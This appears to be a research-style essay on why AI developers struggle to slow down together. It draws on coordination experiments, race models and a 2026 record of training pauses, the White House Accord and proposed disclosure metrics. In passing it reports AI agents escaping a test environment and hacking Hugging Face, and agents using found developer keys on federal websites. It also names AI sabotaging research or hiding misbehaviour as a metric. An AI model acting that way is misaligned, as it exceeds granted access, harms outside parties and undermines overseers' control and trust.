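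This is weaker evidence than it looks that doubt about other players matters more than doubt about the facts, because the comparison is uneven. For a player who faced the £9 fee and did not know how many others there were, there was only about a 72% chance that the game had enough people in it, even if everyone was certain to pay. The prize was therefore worth £8.99 on average. Ioannou and Makris chose the numbers to make staying out slightly better than paying. By contrast, most of the players who were unsure about the prize would have gained by paying if they had trusted the others to pay too.

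Doubt about the number of players may discourage people from paying even when trust in the others would be enough to make it worthwhile. In one session with a £9 fee, the £12.50 prize required only 15 payments, so a player who trusted everyone could expect to get back about £9.99. Yet 3 of the 16 players who didn't know how many were playing paid, compared with 9 of the 17 who did know. The samples were small, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the prize required 13 or 14 payments.

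Ioannou and Makris suggest that people notice some kinds of uncertainty more easily than others. A player can easily see that the game might not have enough people, but has to think about what the others are thinking to see that they might not pay because they are unsure about the prize.

AI developers face a similar doubt if they cannot tell how many companies or state programmes are near the frontier. As in the experiment, trusting the players they know about is not enough. The comparison is imperfect, because an unexpected player in the experiment could supply a missing payment, whereas an unexpected competitor can only weaken a slowdown.

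### The price of depending on other people

In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) asked 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona to choose between a safe sum, which ranged from €1.50 to €15, and an option that paid €15 if enough other members of their group also chose it. The students also chose between the same safe sums and a lottery with a two-in-three chance of €15. The largest safe sum that a student turned down shows roughly how much the group option or the lottery was worth to them.

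For students in Frankfurt who played in groups of seven, this sum averaged about €7.50 for the lottery, which they would lose one time in three. It averaged about €8.60 for a game that required a third of the other players to join, €6.20 if two thirds had to join, and €4.40 if everyone did. They therefore considered the game that needed everyone much riskier than the lottery.

The students had good reason to be wary of joining. Heinemann and colleagues used their choices to calculate how often a randomly chosen group would succeed. Seven Frankfurt students would all have joined only 9% of the time, even when the safe alternative paid €1.50 and success paid each of them €15. Most students still overestimated the chance of success when two thirds or all of the others had to join, and underestimated it when only a third had to. If developers make the same mistake, they will be most overconfident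 about agreements that need every rival to take part.

People might avoid games that depend on others' cooperation because they expect little of others, or because they dislike depending on them at all. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, separated these explanations by changing only what determined which payoff a player received. In a stag hunt, trying to cooperate paid €25 if the other player did too and €5 otherwise. Playing safe paid €15 or €20. The researchers asked 228 participants in Berlin how much money they would accept in place of this game, and in place of lotteries with the same payoffs and either known or unknown odds.

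The typical participant did not dislike depending on another person in itself. But in the stag hunt, participants typically acted as if the outcome they hoped for was about 6.5 percentage points less likely than they had said. If developers did the same, one that called its rival 70% likely to slow would act as if the chance were 63.5%. In the worked example at *p* = 0.5, a developer needs that chance to be 67% before it will slow, so this one would continue.

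This estimate is rough. It leaves out the 102 participants who gave inconsistent answers, and the stag hunt did not clearly differ from the lottery with unknown odds. The pessimism also depends on the kind of game, since the same people were optimistic in a game where each player did better by choosing differently from the other.

### When better facts make people trust each other

In Morris and Shin's theory, players near the switching point remain just as unsure what the others will do even when they have very precise information about the facts. Szkup and Trevino tested the theory on 202 students at New York University, who played in pairs for 50 rounds. In each round, a player could do nothing or pay 18 tokens to invest in a project that usually succeeded only if both players invested. The project's value changed every round, and each player saw an estimate of it that had no error or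 a small, medium or large error.

Players who could rely on each other would have invested whenever the project was worth more than 18 tokens. The players did roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is that more precise information makes players more cautious, because with vague information they rely on knowing that most projects are valuable.

| Error in the estimate | Predicted value above which players invest | Observed value | Observed value when players also reported their beliefs |
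|---|---|---|---|
| None | No single prediction | 22 | Not tested |
| Small | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| Medium | 28 | 40 | 29 |
| Large | 19 | 36 | 41 |

When the errors in their information were small, players earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory. Szkup and Trevino asked some of the players what they believed. These players estimated the project's value fairly accurately, but they expected more cooperation from their partners than the theory predicts when their information was precise, and less when it was vague. Their expectations were mostly right, because their partners reacted to the information in the same way.

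This suggests that clear facts can make people more confident in each other, even if they learn nothing new about each other. But the conditions favoured cooperation. The two players stayed together throughout and saw after each round how many had invested. (Players with small errors also cooperated well when their partners changed every round.) Both also knew that the other's information was as good as their own, whereas an AI developer with excellent data on its own progress does not know how good its rivals' data are.

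### Why the results seem to conflict

Uncertainty about the threshold ended cooperation in Magdeburg, and uncertainty about the number of players nearly ended it in Southampton. Uncertainty about the loss in Magdeburg and about the prize in Southampton had no effect. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, or the number of players was unknown, cooperating would not have been worthwhile even for a player who trusted everyone else completely. With that trust, it would still have been worthwhile when the loss was uncertain, and for most players when the prize was uncertain.

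A doubt's effect on the value of cooperating therefore predicts a group's behavior better than whether the doubt is fundamental or strategic. In the Southampton game, uncertainty about the number of players was as much about the world as about other people, and it mattered because it made even full trust insufficient. Similarly, assurances from rivals will not help an AI developer that is unsure whether slowing would do any good. If the developer is unsure only whether the danger is very bad or extremely bad, more research on that question is unlikely to change its decision.

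Once cooperation is clearly worthwhile, the outcome depends on whether players trust each other, and here too the experiments differ. In Magdeburg, 18 of 20 groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. In Southampton, only half the players paid even when they knew everything, and nobody won the prize.

One likely reason is that the Magdeburg players could tell each other their intentions and the Southampton players could not. The Magdeburg players also needed less confidence in one another. Each paid a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15, so contributing a fair share was worthwhile if there was at least a 35% chance that the others would contribute theirs. A Southampton player who paid £9 for a £12.50 prize needed to be 72% sure that enough others would pay, and one who paid £10 needed to be 80% sure. Developers are likewise more likely to slow together if they would sacrifice little compared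 with the harm from the catastrophe that slowing might prevent, because each then needs less confidence in the others.

### From students to companies and states

The success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often AI developers would cooperate, because they vary a great deal even among similar groups. In one of the games that Heinemann and colleagues studied, seven players chose between a safe €7.50 and a €15 payment that required two thirds of the others to join. The chance of success was 13% for students in Frankfurt and 83% for students in Barcelona. It was 68% among people at a meeting in Cologne, most of whom belonged to Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Szkup and Trevino similarly regard their results as evidence that better information makes coordination more likely, not as an estimate of how likely it is.

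The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over from experiments, especially when it follows from incentives that companies and states also face. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries recognised a limit of 2°C of warming but pledged emission cuts that were almost certain to miss it. The groups in the experiment similarly proposed high targets and contributed little, although climate negotiations have had many other problems, including disputes over who should pay.

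Developers may be less cooperative than students. Magdeburg students who did not know the threshold still contributed 77 chips on average, when a purely self-interested player would have contributed none. Many gave only their cheap chips. A company with professional strategists and demanding shareholders might behave more like the self-interested player. Companies also have to worry about antitrust law when they discuss plans that students could exchange freely. Developers also do not know exactly what their rivals stand to gain or lose, as the students did.

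But unlike the students, companies and governments can change the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country had a reason to join as long as the others did. That incentive did not depend on knowing exactly how much damage the ozone layer could take.

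## Which kind has held developers back in practice?

Developers do not publish their estimates of *p* and *q*, so the best evidence of what keeps them from slowing down is how they respond when circumstances change. If fundamental uncertainty is the main obstacle, they should slow down when evidence of acceleration and danger gets stronger, whether or not they have heard from their rivals. If strategic uncertainty is the main obstacle, stronger evidence should lead only to appeals for coordination, and developers should slow down once rivals give them credible assurance. If their own interests are the main obstacle, neither stronger evidence nor assurance should matter much, and developers would slow down only where they would lose little by it or where public anger made continuing damaging to them.

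By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced short delays without any firm assurance from rivals, but neither had announced a long one. New facts seem to have been enough to prompt the short delays. Either doubt about rivals or commercial interest could explain why neither company announced a long delay.

### The 2023 letter

The leading companies did not agree to the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute's open letter proposed in March 2023. Hassabis's objection, that nobody could have monitored the halt or brought China into it, was mostly strategic. Amodei's was about the technology. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been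 like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

If Amodei was right, a promise from rivals to slow down too would have made no difference in 2023. A developer that expects a slowdown to achieve nothing should refuse to join even if everyone else does. The same is true of a developer in the worked example that puts the chance of self-acceleration below one in three. But he gave this explanation three years later, and it is more flattering than admitting to competitive pressure. By January 2026 he was instead citing the lack of an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries. If he was honest both times, his main obstacle changed from fundamental to strategic uncertainty as AI improved.

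### How developers responded to firmer evidence

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

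At first, companies responded to evidence of acceleration mostly with statements. According to Quartz, Anthropic argued in its June essay that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Anthropic released new models within days. In early September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, a few days before, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Companies would be expected to act this way if strategic uncertainty kept them from slowing, although a company that was never going to slow might have acted the same way.

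Altman said he had felt the Hugging Face incident "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported in July. On 8 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), the company paused some work on Astra and delayed its wider release because the model was so good at hacking. Ten days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its policy's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

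Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its Astra models for two weeks and put later training plans on hold while it improved its safeguards. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work there, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

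OpenAI did not make any of this depend on what its rivals did. That is good evidence that new facts can make a developer slow down, and it contradicts the common claim that competition prevents any company from slowing alone. But much of the danger was to OpenAI itself. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention, whatever its rivals do. In the worked example, a developer that is certain of self-acceleration loses 2 by slowing alone. If continuing would also harm its own business by more than 2, it should slow even if its rival continues.

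A two-week pause also sets a developer back much less than a lasting slowdown, and this one may have set OpenAI back less than usual. Siegler (2026) wrote in mid-August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", and compared the moment to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The developers had no formal agreement, but the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, so OpenAI may have expected its rivals to be delayed too. The lull was brief, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after announcing the delay.

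OpenAI may also have had some of the relevant facts earlier. The New York Times reported in late September that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Perhaps they found the warnings unconvincing, in which case better evidence would have helped. Or perhaps they acted only once the problem was public and ignoring it would hurt the company, as the interest explanation predicts.

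### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September the leaders of four rival developers publicly told each other that they favoured a slower pace. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through.

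The leaders' support for slowing was now close to common knowledge. If each company had been waiting only to learn whether the others were willing, a slowdown should have followed. But the next training pause came two weeks later, for a different reason. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. For example, agents had used developer keys they found to collect data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. Anthropic announced its own delay in training on 30 November, 79 days after the endorsements.

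The endorsements may have had little effect because they were so vague. None of the four leaders said how much their company would slow or when it would start. Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify any promise to slow, and committed Anthropic to admitting them, but they could not verify a slowdown that nobody had specified. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost, but that maintaining confidence in American companies would justify it. A rival could not tell from this whether OpenAI would accept a delay of a week or a year. A company could break such a vague promise and deny having done so, so the promise should barely raise anyone's *q*.

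Besides lacking the willingness to slow down, the companies were still working out what they might promise. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed.

September was therefore a weak test of whether strategic uncertainty holds developers back. It showed that friendly statements are not enough to make them slow down, but the theory predicts slowing only when developers have credible assurance that others will slow too, and nobody had given any. This reasoning is risky because a defender of the theory can explain any failure to slow by saying that the assurance was not credible enough. A proper test will be possible only when one developer can verify that another has slowed by a stated amount.

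The leaders may also have endorsed slowing for reasons that did not involve one another. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act against AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick.

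### What Washington refused and what it offered

The companies could carry out only part of Amodei's plan on their own. Altman said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. But Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and he thought they would need government support to do so. He wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states as well.

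President Trump refused to slow AI development. In late September he agreed with President Xi to share information about AI's dangers, but told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term he had adopted for AI) with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

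*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's terms. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

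As reported, these terms concern how carefully companies develop AI but do not limit how fast they develop it. They could still reduce strategic uncertainty a little, because a developer that trusts its rivals' safeguards has less reason to fear what they will build. But that trust would also make a slowdown seem less necessary.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, four days after pausing training of its latest models. Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

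Supporters of a slowdown can argue that the government's refusal explains the companies' whole record. The companies asked for help with the two things they could not do alone, making an agreement legal and bringing in China, and the government would not limit the pace of development. Under those conditions, even sincere companies would make only short delays.

This persuasively explains why the companies reached no joint agreement, but it is less persuasive about what each did alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, and Altman saw no need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

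Some companies also opposed rules that would have bound their competitors too. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that hesitates to slow down only because it fears falling behind competitors should usually welcome such laws. OpenAI might have had other objections, such as having to follow different rules in each state, and an audit requirement does not itself limit the pace of development. Still, its lobbying is hard to explain by strategic uncertainty alone.

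### Did anyone measurably slow?

Two new models advanced the AI frontier in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked them first and second among all models. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic was slowing parts of its work.

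| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on Astra models for two weeks, and later training plans | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models, until it had more safeguards | Its agents' conduct on government websites |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |
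| From 30 November | Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | A first step towards preventing full self-improvement |

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the six-week delay, and that Amodei was willing to extend it. Compared with OpenAI's pauses, the delay is therefore better evidence that concern about future AI systems can change a developer's conduct. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

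At the past year's pace of about 21 points on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 2.4 points. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the eventual model may be better as a result. The delay was still under way in early December. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it moved the start of pretraining from November to January.

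The 14-day wait is milder still. If Anthropic trained four frontier models a year, the wait would keep its newest model out of this research for about 15% of the year (56 days), and its researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei acknowledged that he had earlier called for 60 days. With four models a year, a 60-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research for about two-thirds of the year.

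By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed particular pieces of work for weeks at a time, but public measures of AI progress had not yet shown a slowdown at the frontier. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 159 in March to 169 with GPT-6 Astra in early September, or about 1.7 points a month, and then to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, or about 2.3 points a month. Two intervals are too few to show that progress sped up, and much of the work on the November models was probably done before the autumn.

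### Does commercial interest explain more?

Critics of the companies have a simpler explanation, that they say what is popular but do what is profitable. Karpf (2026) makes this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." On this view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require of others. Anthropic would also revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

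Events over the next two months fitted this well. Basu reported that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company released its best model on 9 November, listed its shares later that month and announced its delay less than two weeks later. A company that wanted to appear responsible while giving up as little as possible might have chosen the same order. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* treats that promise as the one commitment that could have stopped a release, though it accepts the company's reasoning.

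OpenAI's record is similar. Altman postponed its share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which seems to be a real sacrifice. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was still trying to raise money to grow.

Commercial interest explains the timing of these events better than their direction. A purely commercial company that had just acquired public shareholders would have little reason to delay its next model by six weeks when no incident had forced it to. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his view that complying with federal law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. Both positions would expose Anthropic to extra costs. They are only proposals, but a company seeking regulation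 purely for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite.

Selling shares is also weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than Karpf suggests. A company that would gladly slow down with its rivals, but does not trust them to slow down too, still has to raise money to keep up. Both Karpf's explanation and strategic uncertainty therefore predict the share sale.

Anthropic also has a reason to lead beyond money. Amodei's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices can succeed commercially and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. In November Amodei acknowledged that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and encouraging others to do both. A developer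 that believes its lead makes everyone safer has a reason to continue even if its rivals would slow down.

Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Acting alone, Anthropic has delayed one training run by at least six weeks, which is between 6% and 12% of that time. If he is sincere, most of the gap between the two is due to rivals. If Karpf is right, much of it would remain even if every rival slowed. If OpenAI and Google verifiably matched the six weeks, Anthropic would be willing to go further if strategic uncertainty had been holding it back, perhaps by adopting the 60-day wait, but would find a new reason not to if the cause was commercial interest.

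### Why the explanations are hard to separate

In the five months or so between the Hugging Face disclosure and early December 2026, evidence of acceleration, frightening incidents, rivals' endorsements, an election campaign and two share offerings all affected the same companies. When Anthropic delayed its training run, it had stronger evidence about AI progress than in June, friendlier statements from its rivals and new money from investors, so we can't tell from this one decision which of these mattered.

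Nobody knows what the companies would have done otherwise, either. A developer might announce a delay that a chip shortage or late work would have forced anyway, and it might slow something down without saying so. Training also takes months, so a slowdown begun in September might not affect released models until 2027. The lack of any visible slowdown is therefore good evidence that the companies did not stop, but it does little to show whether they have begun to slow.

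The record counts against the extreme version of each explanation. Leaders who say they are convinced of the danger have slowed by no more than a few weeks, which suggests that fundamental uncertainty is not the only obstacle. OpenAI's pause in August shows that strategic uncertainty does not rule out all restraint without assurance. Anthropic delayed its next model, which it probably would not have done if only interests mattered.

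### Does everyone face the same obstacle?

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say that AI is accelerating its own development and that the danger is serious. If they mean it, more evidence of danger will not change their decisions much, and rivals or their own interests must be what keeps them from slowing down. Not all of their staff accept that excuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but believed that Anthropic was trying its best.

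In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Its position was therefore not simply that it would slow if others did. Altman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. A company could accept such limits and still develop AI as fast as possible until it reached them.

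Trailing companies have different incentives. A joint slowdown keeps them behind, but a slowdown by the leaders alone gives them time to catch up. Musk may have endorsed Amodei's essay sincerely, or because SpaceXAI would gain if Anthropic and OpenAI held back. The public delays all came from the two leading companies, so there is little evidence of his motive. Meta signed the Accord but was not one of the four companies that endorsed a slower pace in September.

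Officials in Washington gave all three kinds of reasons against slowing AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a strategic one: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this means a verified Chinese slowdown might change his mind. Trump considers fears about AI overblown, which is a view about the facts. He also said, "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way." If Trump values the lead for its own sake, his interests conflict with China's, and a Chinese promise to slow down might only encourage him to extend the lead. Since Trump's view prevailed, assurance that China would slow down would probably not have been enough to change American policy in 2026.

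Amodei tried to answer the administration by arguing that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared this slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. But he accepted that American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows. He thought that if they slowed any further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

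Beijing had reason to distrust that argument. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic". Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was reconsidering the pace of development as the American executives were. Chinese leaders may doubt the danger, suspect American motives or want to catch up, and their public response is consistent with all three. The strategic doubt is at least reasonable, because the American government had said openly that it would not slow down, and a Chinese developer that expected American companies to continue would have been right.

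## Would more openness about AI progress help rivals slow together?

Publishing how fast AI is advancing can make rivals more willing to slow down if it shows that the danger is real, or more eager to race if it shows that the prize is large. It can also show competitors how close the race is. If they are far apart, both may relax, but if they are nearly level, each may cut corners on safety to get ahead.

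The same data can reveal both the danger of AI progress and the value of winning. In the worked example, a developer that puts the chance of self-acceleration at 50% needs to be 67% sure that its rival will slow before it will slow too. If newly published data raise its estimate to 70% and nothing else changes, it needs to be only 44% sure. But the data may also persuade it that winning is worth more than it thought. If its payoff for continuing while the rival slows also rises from −6 to −2, it needs to be 84% sure, so the data have made it less willing to slow even though it is more worried. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reason for doubting that any arms control agreement would hold.

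### How knowing the gap can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of what competitors learn about each other. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

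In this model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster for a team. Slowing down means choosing more safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. The table gives their formulas for *n* teams and the resulting risk for two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

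| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | µ / (*ne*) | 0% |
| Only its own | *x* / (*ne* − *e* + 1) | 33% |
| Everyone's | Δ / *e* | 42% |

Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader knows it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. Suppose instead that the weaker team's capability is 0.4. A leader that knows only its own capability still runs a 20% risk, but one that knows it is 1.2 ahead chooses full safety, which eliminates the risk.

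Openness therefore helps when the teams are far apart in capability, but it does more harm than good here because close races, where it hurts, are common. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the risk is high whenever the top two are close. Doubling µ to 4, which makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, lowers the risk from 33% to 8% when teams know only their own capability, but only from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's.

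The paper's summary says that more knowledge means more danger, but its formulas allow an exception. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Teams that mind losing less need a smaller lead to feel safe, so seeing the gap reassures them more often. The number of competitors can also matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, and *e* and µ back at 1 and 2, the risk is 60% when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and 67% whether they know only their own or everyone's.

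### When the result reverses

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. *m* measures how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version.

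Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if the race is highly decisive, and safer if it is not. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9, the switch comes when decisiveness, *m*, is 6. At that level, a state that abandoned all safety would beat an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8% of the time. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning to only about 82%. If racing in that model is comparable to abandoning safety in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this corresponds to an *m* of about 1.5, where openness about capabilities would help.

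The reversal happens because close rivals who can see each other's positions quickly become more careful once luck matters enough that cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. A weak state that cannot see its rival's position keeps cutting corners for longer. Knowing nothing, even about oneself, is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but a frontier developer can hardly avoid knowing its own.

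Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, also launched in October 1957, showed publicly that the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead in space. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

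Credible openness about missiles might have prevented a dangerous race, but openness about satellites seems to have started one. The missile case is less convincing than it looks, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead. Better support comes from Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

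Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so it is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress accurately, and they worked in secret and took more risks. Self-acceleration could also make the AI race more decisive, because a small lead would grow. Publishing evidence of it might therefore persuade rivals that the race is decisive, and make them more likely to cut corners if they also learn that they are evenly matched. But developers copy each other's methods, which makes a lead worth less.

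Very hostile rivals may keep racing even when the gap between them is wide. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind waits until it has caught up. But a wider gap raises the risk when they are very hostile, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work. An American announcement of a large lead over China might therefore slow the race or lead China to take more risks, depending on how much its leaders fear losing.

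In both models, each side chooses once and already knows how safety affects the chance of disaster, so openness cannot help it learn that the danger is greater than it thought or respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with an agreement under which firms promise to share very large profits from AI. Firms are often more willing to join when they know everyone's capability. Information about who is ahead therefore becomes less dangerous and more useful once rivals have an arrangement for restraint.

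### What could developers disclose?

Developers can publish figures that reveal more about the danger than about who is ahead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this, and assesses how sensitive each would be to share. The table lists six of the measures, with the effect each would probably have on rivals.

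| Measure | What it mainly reveals | Probable effect on rivals | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which AI sabotages research or hides misbehaviour | Danger | Favours slowing | Moderate to high |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Danger, and how much work AI does | Mostly favours slowing | Moderate to high |
| Staff estimates of AI's help, for safety and capabilities teams | Whether safety is keeping up | Favours slowing if it is not | Low |
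| Computing's share of research spending | How far AI has replaced people | Could favour either | Moderate |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given test score | Speed of progress | Favours racing if it exposes a close race | Low to moderate |
| Division of computing power between research, training and customers | A company's resources and strategy | Favours racing if it exposes a close race | High |

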